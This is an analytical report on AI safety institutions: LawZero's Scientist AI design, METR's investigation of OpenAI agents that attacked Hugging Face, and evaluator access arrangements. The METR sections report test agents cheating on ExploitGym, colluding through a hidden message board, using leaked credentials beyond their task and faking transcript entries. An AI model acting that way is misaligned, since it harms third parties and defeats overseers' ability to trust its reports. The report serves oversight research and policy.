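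Canada has come closest to asking for shared laboratories. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told a London audience that like-minded countries should form coalitions to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Canada and Germany have both committed money to LawZero, a nonprofit that neither government runs. This gives Bengio one lab of the kind he described in 2023, but not yet a network of them.

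## LawZero: a nonprofit lab in practice

OpenAI took on investors in 2019 because donors would not pay for all the compute it needed. LawZero faced a similar funding shortage and turned to governments. In September 2026, fifteen months after its launch, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. LawZero has published a design for its Scientist AI and a mathematical argument that the design is safe, but it doesn't expect to show working products until 2027.

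### From Mila to two governments

Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, says the work began in the spring of 2024, when Bengio had concluded that public warnings were not enough. Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, incubated the project and still houses it. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million, or about US$30 million if Be Giant gives the figure in Canadian dollars. Its donors include the Gates Foundation, the grant-makers Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

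By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff. Sam Ramadori, who used to run a building-management software company, leads it with Bengio. He told Patriquin he could see it growing to 100 staff within a year and to well over 300 later.

In January 2026 LawZero announced a board of six, chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The other members were the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano, and Bengio himself. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. The two bodies are supposed to hold LawZero to its mission of developing AI as a global public good. Their priorities for the year also included raising money, planning for compute and expanding abroad.

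Four of the six directors had no other announced role at LawZero or Mila, and none came from a frontier developer. A disagreement with Bengio would be the hardest test for this board. OpenAI's directors lost a similar fight in 2023 because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them. LawZero's staff have no shares to protect, which removes one reason for a revolt. But LawZero's research programme, its donors and much of its recruiting depend on Bengio's reputation, so he would have considerable leverage even without a board majority.

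By February 2026, Canada and Germany had publicly named LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation in a joint declaration on AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The alliance launched alongside it aims to reduce the two countries' dependence on foreign technology, but Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the Germans were keen because they believed Canada was taking the lead on AI governance (Karadeglija, 2026). That summer Ramadori was seeking federal money, partly to pay for compute.

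In July the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources to LawZero, which announced the gift that month without giving its value. Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose race Bengio wants to slow, and it has invested in Safe Superintelligence. Such a gift gives Nvidia no vote at LawZero, but a lab that trains its models on donated computing has to plan for the donations to end.

On 16 September 2026 LawZero announced the Canadian and German commitment. Journal du Canada's *Le Canada accélère sur l'intelligence artificielle avec de nouveaux investissements* reports that Canada plans to contribute C$150 million and Germany €100 million. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and hire more researchers. It will also set up dedicated compute in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, so it will depend less on gifts like Nvidia's.

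### How Scientist AI should work

LawZero's researchers think of an agent as something that combines intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces unwanted goals to how companies now train AI. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. Then its developers reward it for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to seek approval through flattery or deception.

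Bengio's team proposed the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal design with three stages.

First, the developers rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "I will never let them switch me off." An ordinary model learns to produce sentences like it. The Scientist AI would instead receive a record that a character in the novel says this, which is true whatever anyone thinks of the sentiment, and would have to explain why someone wrote it. The developers treat newspaper articles and scientific papers the same way. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs go into the data as facts.

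Second, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, including each recorded claim. If ten newspapers report the same chemical leak, for example, the Predictor has to compare the chance that the leak happened with the chance that nine of them copied a mistake from the tenth. It can answer immediately, or a second component, the Explainer, can first propose relevant statements in plain language for the Predictor to assess. In that case, the answer comes with a list of reasons that a person can check.

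The third stage is deployment. The Predictor only supplies probabilities, and ordinary code around it determines what to do with them. This code includes the guardrail, which withholds an answer or blocks an action when the estimated harm is too high. Anything resembling choosing or planning should happen in this code, where auditors can read it.

Training must also follow a rule the paper calls consequence invariance. Nobody may reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. The Predictor can forecast that publishing a certain answer would start a panic, but training never rewards or penalizes it because the panic happened. LawZero can record the panic as data for a later system, but can't use it to choose between versions of the current one.

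### From competing theories to a blocked action

Suppose another company's agent wants to install a software update on a hospital's network. The Scientist AI has two theories. One says the update is genuine, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. The other says someone has tampered with it, and puts the chance at 30%. If the evidence gives the first theory a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, the estimated chance of harm is

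0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 0.09% + 3% = 3.09%

A guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the update. It would have allowed the update if it had used only the likelier theory, because nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the theory that is probably false.

The weights come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each theory's starting weight by how well the theory predicted the evidence. If both theories began with equal weight, 0.9 and 0.1 mean that the evidence was nine times as likely under the first. To bring the estimate below 1%, the second theory's weight has to fall to 3%, so the evidence as a whole would have to be about 32 times as likely under the first. The hospital could try to get the additional evidence by inspecting the update, so a block does not have to be final.

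The 1% limit is a simplification. Bengio and colleagues compare the probability of harm if the AI acts with the probability of harm if it abstains. They convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and block the action if the logarithm of the ratio of the first odds to the second is above a threshold. The comparison matters when doing nothing is also dangerous, as it would be if hackers were already attacking the hospital.

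| Chance of harm without the update | Chance of harm with it | Ratio of the odds | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.09% | 6.3 | 1.85 |
| 3% | 3.09% | 1.03 | 0.03 |

A guardrail that lets the odds of harm double has a threshold of 0.69. It blocks the update in the first row and allows the one in the second. Those results seem sensible, but a relative limit permits much larger increases in risk when the risk is already high. Doubling the odds raises a 0.1% chance of harm to 0.2%, but a 10% chance to 18%.

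Small risks can also add up. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance of causing harm, each passes a 1% limit, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 60%. Agents can take thousands of actions in a single task. A guardrail would therefore need either a very low limit or a way to assess whole plans as well as single actions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using the guardrail before an agent is released, too. During the agent's training, the guardrail could suggest safer changes, write stress tests and flag dangerous cases the developers missed.

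### The argument that training won't produce a dangerous Predictor

Training could still go wrong and produce a Predictor that calls a dangerous plan safe. The central theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C measures how much training can increase that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the theorem is uninformative, because it only limits the probability to at most one, which is true of every probability.

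The researchers expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that take many errors or very large ones. To help a rogue agent carry out a long plan, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and consistently. They expect C to be modest because, under consequence invariance, training does not reward the Predictor for helping the plan along.

The first expectation depends on how the errors arise. Suppose a plan works only if the Predictor underestimates harm on 20 separate questions, and a randomly chosen Predictor has a 10% chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in a hundred billion billion. But a single false belief, say about how a virus spreads, could cause all 20 errors, and then the chance could be close to 10%. The theorem still holds in that case, but it is much less reassuring because R is no longer small.

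Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they leave a lot out. They measure safety against the best estimate that the available data supports, which may be wrong about a danger nobody has recorded. They don't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute, people who misuse an honest Predictor, attackers who write queries to fool it, or interactions between several Predictors. The rest of the design depends on rewriting the training data, but they only list what the rewriting must achieve and have no finished method for doing it. People writing about politics or medicine often mix report, opinion and inference in one sentence, so the rewriting may be the hardest engineering problem.

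### Experiments and a change of plan

LawZero has more theory than experimental results so far. Its research page lists an experiment by Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues on whether language models can detect interference with their internal workings. The researchers took open models with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and disturbed each model's internal signals while the model read one particular sentence, either by switching some signals off or by adding random noise. They then gave the model a multiple-choice question about which sentence was disturbed or which kind of disturbance was used.

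All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds apart. One model, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples. Its accuracy improved as the disturbance grew stronger and fell when the researchers gave it examples with the labels swapped, which suggests that it already linked each kind to the correct label to some degree.

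Developers sometimes switch signals off during training to make a model more robust, and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that can detect these changes might be able to tell when it is being trained, and could behave well only then. This risk is a reason to want the Scientist AI that LawZero is planning, but the experiment used ordinary language models, so it doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would work.

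In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* reported. He still thought so in November, but he told CBS News that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and then the attack on Hugging Face, had made him expect serious trouble sooner. LawZero had therefore moved to shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that there is a way to train AI that does not almost systematically lead to reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score and trying to hide it.

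Bengio explained the aim by extending his comparison with drivers and speed detectors, saying that drivers who believe God is watching will keep to the limit everywhere because they don't think they can hide. To demonstrate this convincingly in AI, researchers would have to train two models of the same size, one in the usual way and the other in LawZero's, and count how often each cheats when it has reason to think nobody is checking. They would also have to measure how much useful work each model does, since a model could avoid cheating by refusing every task.

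The new aim is less ambitious than building an AI with no goals of its own, but LawZero could test the approach on fairly small models, and a frontier developer could adopt the result without giving up agents. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A system that only answers questions can still do a great deal of harm. A criminal could write a thousand versions of an email to a bank employee, ask the Predictor how likely each is to get a transfer approved, and send the best one. If a short program then reads the employee's reply and repeats the process, the program and the Predictor together make an agent that pursues the criminal's goal, even though the Predictor contributes no goal of its own.

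Bengio and colleagues concede that people could still use the Predictor as part of an agent, because their guarantees cover only goals that arise inside it. In LawZero's design, the guardrail would check each step and refuse to help with the email. But whoever controls the software can remove the guardrail, so the objection depends mostly on who has the model. LawZero can insist on the guardrail if it keeps the model on its own computers and answers queries from outside, but not if it publishes the model or a thief copies it. Bengio's wish to treat AI as a global public good therefore can't extend to giving away the finished system.

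A subtler worry is that some part of the Predictor might begin to plan for itself, because it has to model how people and other agents plan in order to predict their behavior. Researchers who study this problem have long pointed out that an AI's answers may not match what it has worked out internally. LawZero replies that the Explainer has to state its reasons in words and the Predictor checks each of them, so a consistent lie would show up in the reasons or reduce accuracy in training. Bengio and colleagues admit that this works only for what the system can put into words. For the rest, they rely on the theorem, which depends on the two quantities that nobody has measured.

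Some forecasts also affect the events they predict. Suppose a bank will probably survive if the Scientist AI's announced chance of failure is 5%, but will probably fail if it is 90%, because customers will rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would prove accurate. In LawZero's design, the surrounding code chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit. This keeps the Predictor from steering events, but people still have to write the criteria. They also have to decide what counts as harm, because the designers don't claim that the system will discover the truth about contested moral questions.

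### Can a checker keep up with what it checks?

A guardrail has to understand an agent's plan well enough to recognize its dangers. Bengio's team accepts that this requires a guardrail about as capable as the agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone with such a guardrail would still use the untrusted agent.

LawZero answers that companies are already deploying powerful agents, whether or not that is wise, so a check on those agents is useful even if a better system would make them unnecessary. In the longer run, Bengio wants to replace them with agents built on the Scientist AI itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the guardrail on another developer's agent as one more line of defence and says that further research must establish whether it could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its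 goals.

These are reasonable answers, but LawZero's checker would still need to keep pace with the agents of companies that spend far more than C$300 million, which would be expensive. A checker that costs as much to run as the agent would also double the customer's bill and slow the work down, and a company in a race would be tempted to use it only on actions that already look risky. LawZero may be able to manage with a less expensive checker, because recognising that a command would delete a hospital's records is easier than writing good hospital software. This advantage is smaller for a long plan whose steps each look harmless, and such plans are also the most dangerous.

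Where a guardrail is installed matters as much as how well it works. A business that uses Claude or Gemini could perhaps install one on its own systems without asking Anthropic or Google, because the business controls which commands its computers will accept. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, where only OpenAI could have installed a guardrail. An outside organization that owns the guardrail would therefore still need the AI company's cooperation in the cases that alarmed Bengio most.

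### LawZero against Bengio's plan of 2023

LawZero meets some of the conditions that Bengio set for publicly funded labs in 2023 and falls short of others.

| What Bengio asked for in 2023 | LawZero in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit that no government runs | A nonprofit with its own board |
| Money from several democracies | Commitments from two, alongside private donors |
| Several labs in different countries | One organisation, with offices in Montreal and soon Berlin |
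| AI at least as capable as a rogue system | A guardrail first, and possibly a full model later |
| No pursuit of economic or military dominance | Funding that ministers justify by national "sovereign" capacity |
| An umbrella body linked to the United Nations | An advisory council of its own |

LawZero will still be a single organisation, rather than a network, with its Berlin office. The researchers there will answer to the same board and pursue the same design, so they offer little protection if the design is flawed or the organisation fails. Having two government funders is safer than having one, but if either withdrew, LawZero would lose about half its public money. The loss would do more harm after LawZero had expanded, when it would have several hundred salaries and a large computing bill to pay.

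The money's purpose is a more serious departure. In LawZero's announcement, Solomon said that the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and ensure the safe and responsible development of the next generation of AI, "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, spoke of good jobs and helping Canadian industries compete. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, welcomed the gain in technological sovereignty. Bengio did too, saying the money would improve both countries' technological sovereignty while advancing safe AI for the world.

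Canada can want sovereignty, in the sense of not depending on American models, without wanting dominance over anyone, and a minister who spends C$150 million has to tell voters what they will get for it. Bengio also needed the money, and two governments that agree on safety for partly selfish reasons are still funding it. But Bengio warned in 2023 about national interest guiding a lab's work, and that could happen here. LawZero might want to give a safety method to every country while Ottawa would prefer Canadian companies to have it first. Their interests could also conflict if LawZero found cheaper compute abroad or discovered that a Canadian company's model was unsafe.

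That last case could soon become awkward. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the lab might work with companies including Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build its methods into their models. Solomon has praised LawZero and Cohere together. If the partnership goes ahead, the government will be both backing LawZero and encouraging a company that uses its work.

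LawZero told BetaKit that it chose the nonprofit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures". The form frees it from shareholders but protects it much less from a government that supplies most of its budget. It also doesn't rule out customers, since LawZero is developing products to sell. Ramadori played down the commercial side, telling Patriquin that "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place" if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

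Most software companies study how customers react to different versions of a product and choose the one they like best. LawZero's own rule of consequence invariance forbids it to choose its Predictor that way. A company that depended on sales would find this rule very hard to keep, so public money helps protect the method. Customers could still press for a looser threshold in the code around the Predictor, because each blocked action slows them down. If customers set the threshold themselves, a careless company could choose one that blocks too little, but if LawZero sets it, the board will have to resist pressure from paying customers.

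The public terms of the Canadian and German funding set a maximum, so LawZero may receive less. They also include each country's planned contribution and how LawZero intends to use the money. LawZero did not say in its announcement when the governments will pay, what it must achieve to receive the full amount, who will own its inventions, or whether either government can delay a publication. A government's power to delay publication would affect LawZero's independence more than a government seat on the board, because the other directors could outvote a government director but could not override a veto.

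## Outside evaluators and government testing institutes

Outside evaluators need a developer to give them access, unlike LawZero, which can develop its Scientist AI without help from OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer's conditions affect what the public learns. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good example because METR published the terms it worked under along with its findings.

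### How METR came to investigate OpenAI

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It started as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack, it published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, according to METR's *Updates*. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

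No regulator ordered the investigation, so METR and OpenAI negotiated its limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. Six resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.

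Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, although the original plan was for two. They started with transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, about 285 by the end of the second visit. METR pointed out that this left gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used a shared message board. METR revised its report heavily each time it went back. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the public would have received a much weaker report under METR's name.

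METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

### What METR found

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given an impossible task started looking for ways to cheat.

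OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, and one of them worked out how to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they found out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They thought this wasn't enough, because they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. The scorer made no such check, so they could have just submitted the flags.

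This mistake led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets and began running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. METR looked separately at the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% of them took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

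Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Testing models shortly before release, as most evaluators have done, would not have covered this model. METR had already tried a different approach that spring in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined four companies as a whole and assessed whether the agents they used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company has a new product.

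### What METR could not check

OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both fell outside the agreed dates. METR also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, or to find out how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry METR would like, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take months.

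METR couldn't run the internal model either. OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't test whether the model would do something worse in other circumstances.

Some of the evidence was unreliable because the agents had tampered with it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The fakes METR found were obvious small trials, and it saw no sign of more ambitious ones but couldn't rule them out.

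Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than three people could read in six days. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A model from another company would have had less of a conflict of interest, but using one would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's model read its confidential records.

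### Who decided what the public could read

OpenAI had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR kept the right to state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and it stated that OpenAI had not. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

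In an unusually candid footnote, METR says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Even an evaluator that refuses payment has a reason to be tactful if it needs companies to invite it back.

METR could not order OpenAI to act on the findings. OpenAI chose its own remedies and wrote its own report, which METR did not see before publication. A LessWrong commenter on METR's report wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes. The NTSB cannot order an airline to change its procedures either, but it can demand evidence, and it publishes its conclusions without the airline's consent.

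### METR and the government institutes

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

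Britain founded its institute in 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. The United States followed within months with an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency in the Department of Commerce. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

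| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, with free model use from the companies | British taxpayers | American taxpayers |
| Who governs | Its own leadership and board | The British government | The American government |
| Who grants access | The companies | The companies, and in practice the US government | The companies |
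| Who decides what is published | METR, within agreed redactions | The government, within its agreements with companies | The government, within its agreements with companies |

Unlike a nonprofit, a government testing institute doesn't have to please donors to fund its work. It can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, which matters for testing whether a model could help someone build a bomb or attack a power grid. But its priorities can change with the government, and it may hesitate to embarrass companies that ministers want to attract. A nonprofit such as METR can be blunter about a company, but it can only assess what the company lets it see.

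None of the three has a right to enter a company that refuses. Companies probably find it harder to refuse their own government than a nonprofit, even when testing is voluntary, because the government can also regulate them, investigate them or buy their products. The British institute has less influence of this kind over American companies.

### The American block on British testing

In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise on a public model. They also planned to explore staff exchanges, according to FedScoop's *Department of Commerce announces US, UK AI safety partnership*. In late September 2026 the White House asked American developers to stop giving their new models to the British institute before release.

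Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the administration thought the United States should be first to check the systems because their developers are American. There is a security case for this, since each additional tester is another place from which someone could steal an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities. But Britain had been testing such models for two years, and its institute was the best-funded government body doing this work.

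The companies did not object, according to Kommersant. Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from British officials, LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. So the institute lost its access even though its funding, staff and legal position in Britain had not changed.

After lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, the White House withdrew its request that AI developers not share models. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, in a story relayed by Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, and Narayan announced the new arrangement the next day. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed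 about the permanence of any outcome".

The block lasted only a few weeks, but it showed the risk of relying on governments for independent testing. Although governments can protect evaluators from companies, they can also order companies to shut evaluators out. An evaluator in a country without frontier developers would be more secure if a treaty guaranteed its access than if that access depended on good relations between ministers.

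### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access at OpenAI might have noticed the message boards in May.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Accenture may still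 do careful work, but publishing something that damaged Anthropic would put more than one contract at risk.

Publication rights were the main point of dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited sources who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

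Companies have some reason to fear that sharing trade secrets with outside evaluators will expose them. METR, which works with several competing developers, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. How a company trained a model is valuable to its rivals, and may also explain why the model cheats.

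On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
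| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None announced |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As in tier 2 | METR |

METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than those it had at OpenAI in July. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may tell the public if it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says the six evaluators work in isolation even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

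Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there and work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR and has no legal duty to keep it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure behind them. He says that six people with an employee's access also face the same overwhelming volume of documents as an employee, and will miss things.

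METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research, and published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. Earlier, in March, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A nonprofit and a company can do useful work on voluntary terms while they get along, but nobody has yet seen how these terms would hold up if METR concluded that a model worth billions of dollars was unsafe to release.

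### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms and praises the choice of organisations, but argues that they get much less access than Altman had promised. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
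- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

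Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI illustrate how such agreements work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also means that an employee's warning about something undocumented might never reach the public.

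Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because an internal model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face.

None of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an embedded evaluator's main job. In OpenAI's defense, no law required any of this, the agreements are pilots, and nobody has settled standards for embedded evaluation. OpenAI has also let outsiders look for embarrassing faults. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

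The evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, working from OpenAI's office is less useful to an evaluator than it was. Private interviews with staff, which METR has asked developers to allow, would help.

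### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires its most polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative in 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

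They left about half the plants under the old system. For the others, they made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- The auditors received a flat fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

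Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

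A little arithmetic shows why the changes worked well together. Suppose a false pass keeps a client who will bring the auditor R dollars in future profit. A recheck catches the false report with probability b, and being caught costs the auditor P dollars. Lying pays if

R > b × P

If R is $1 million and b is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to make honesty more profitable. Few auditors could afford that. Random assignment removes the link between a favourable report and future work, so R falls to zero and even a modest penalty is enough. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each would have achieved alone, apart from some evidence on the accuracy bonus, which the researchers added later.

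### What carries over to AI

The arrangement closest to Gujarat's old system is one in which a company picks and pays its own evaluator, as Anthropic does with Accenture. METR takes no fees, but it still benefits from being invited back, and its footnote about tact suggests that this has some influence. Paying evaluators from a central pool would solve Accenture's problem but do little about METR's. To reduce both, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator, and the developer would have to give access to whoever was chosen.

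There are very few qualified evaluators. METR is the only one that is both in Anthropic's top tier and among OpenAI's four choices. Random assignment would still work with a small pool, since an evaluator's chance of being drawn again wouldn't depend on what it reported, but the small pool causes other problems. Goodfire can't stand in for SecureBio, because studying the inside of a neural network requires different skills from judging a biological weapons risk. A recheck needs a second expert team, whose members may know the first team well. It's hard to threaten a dishonest evaluator with expulsion if that would remove a quarter of the country's capacity. METR could also become a single point of failure, because its mistakes or capture would undermine several companies' checks at once.

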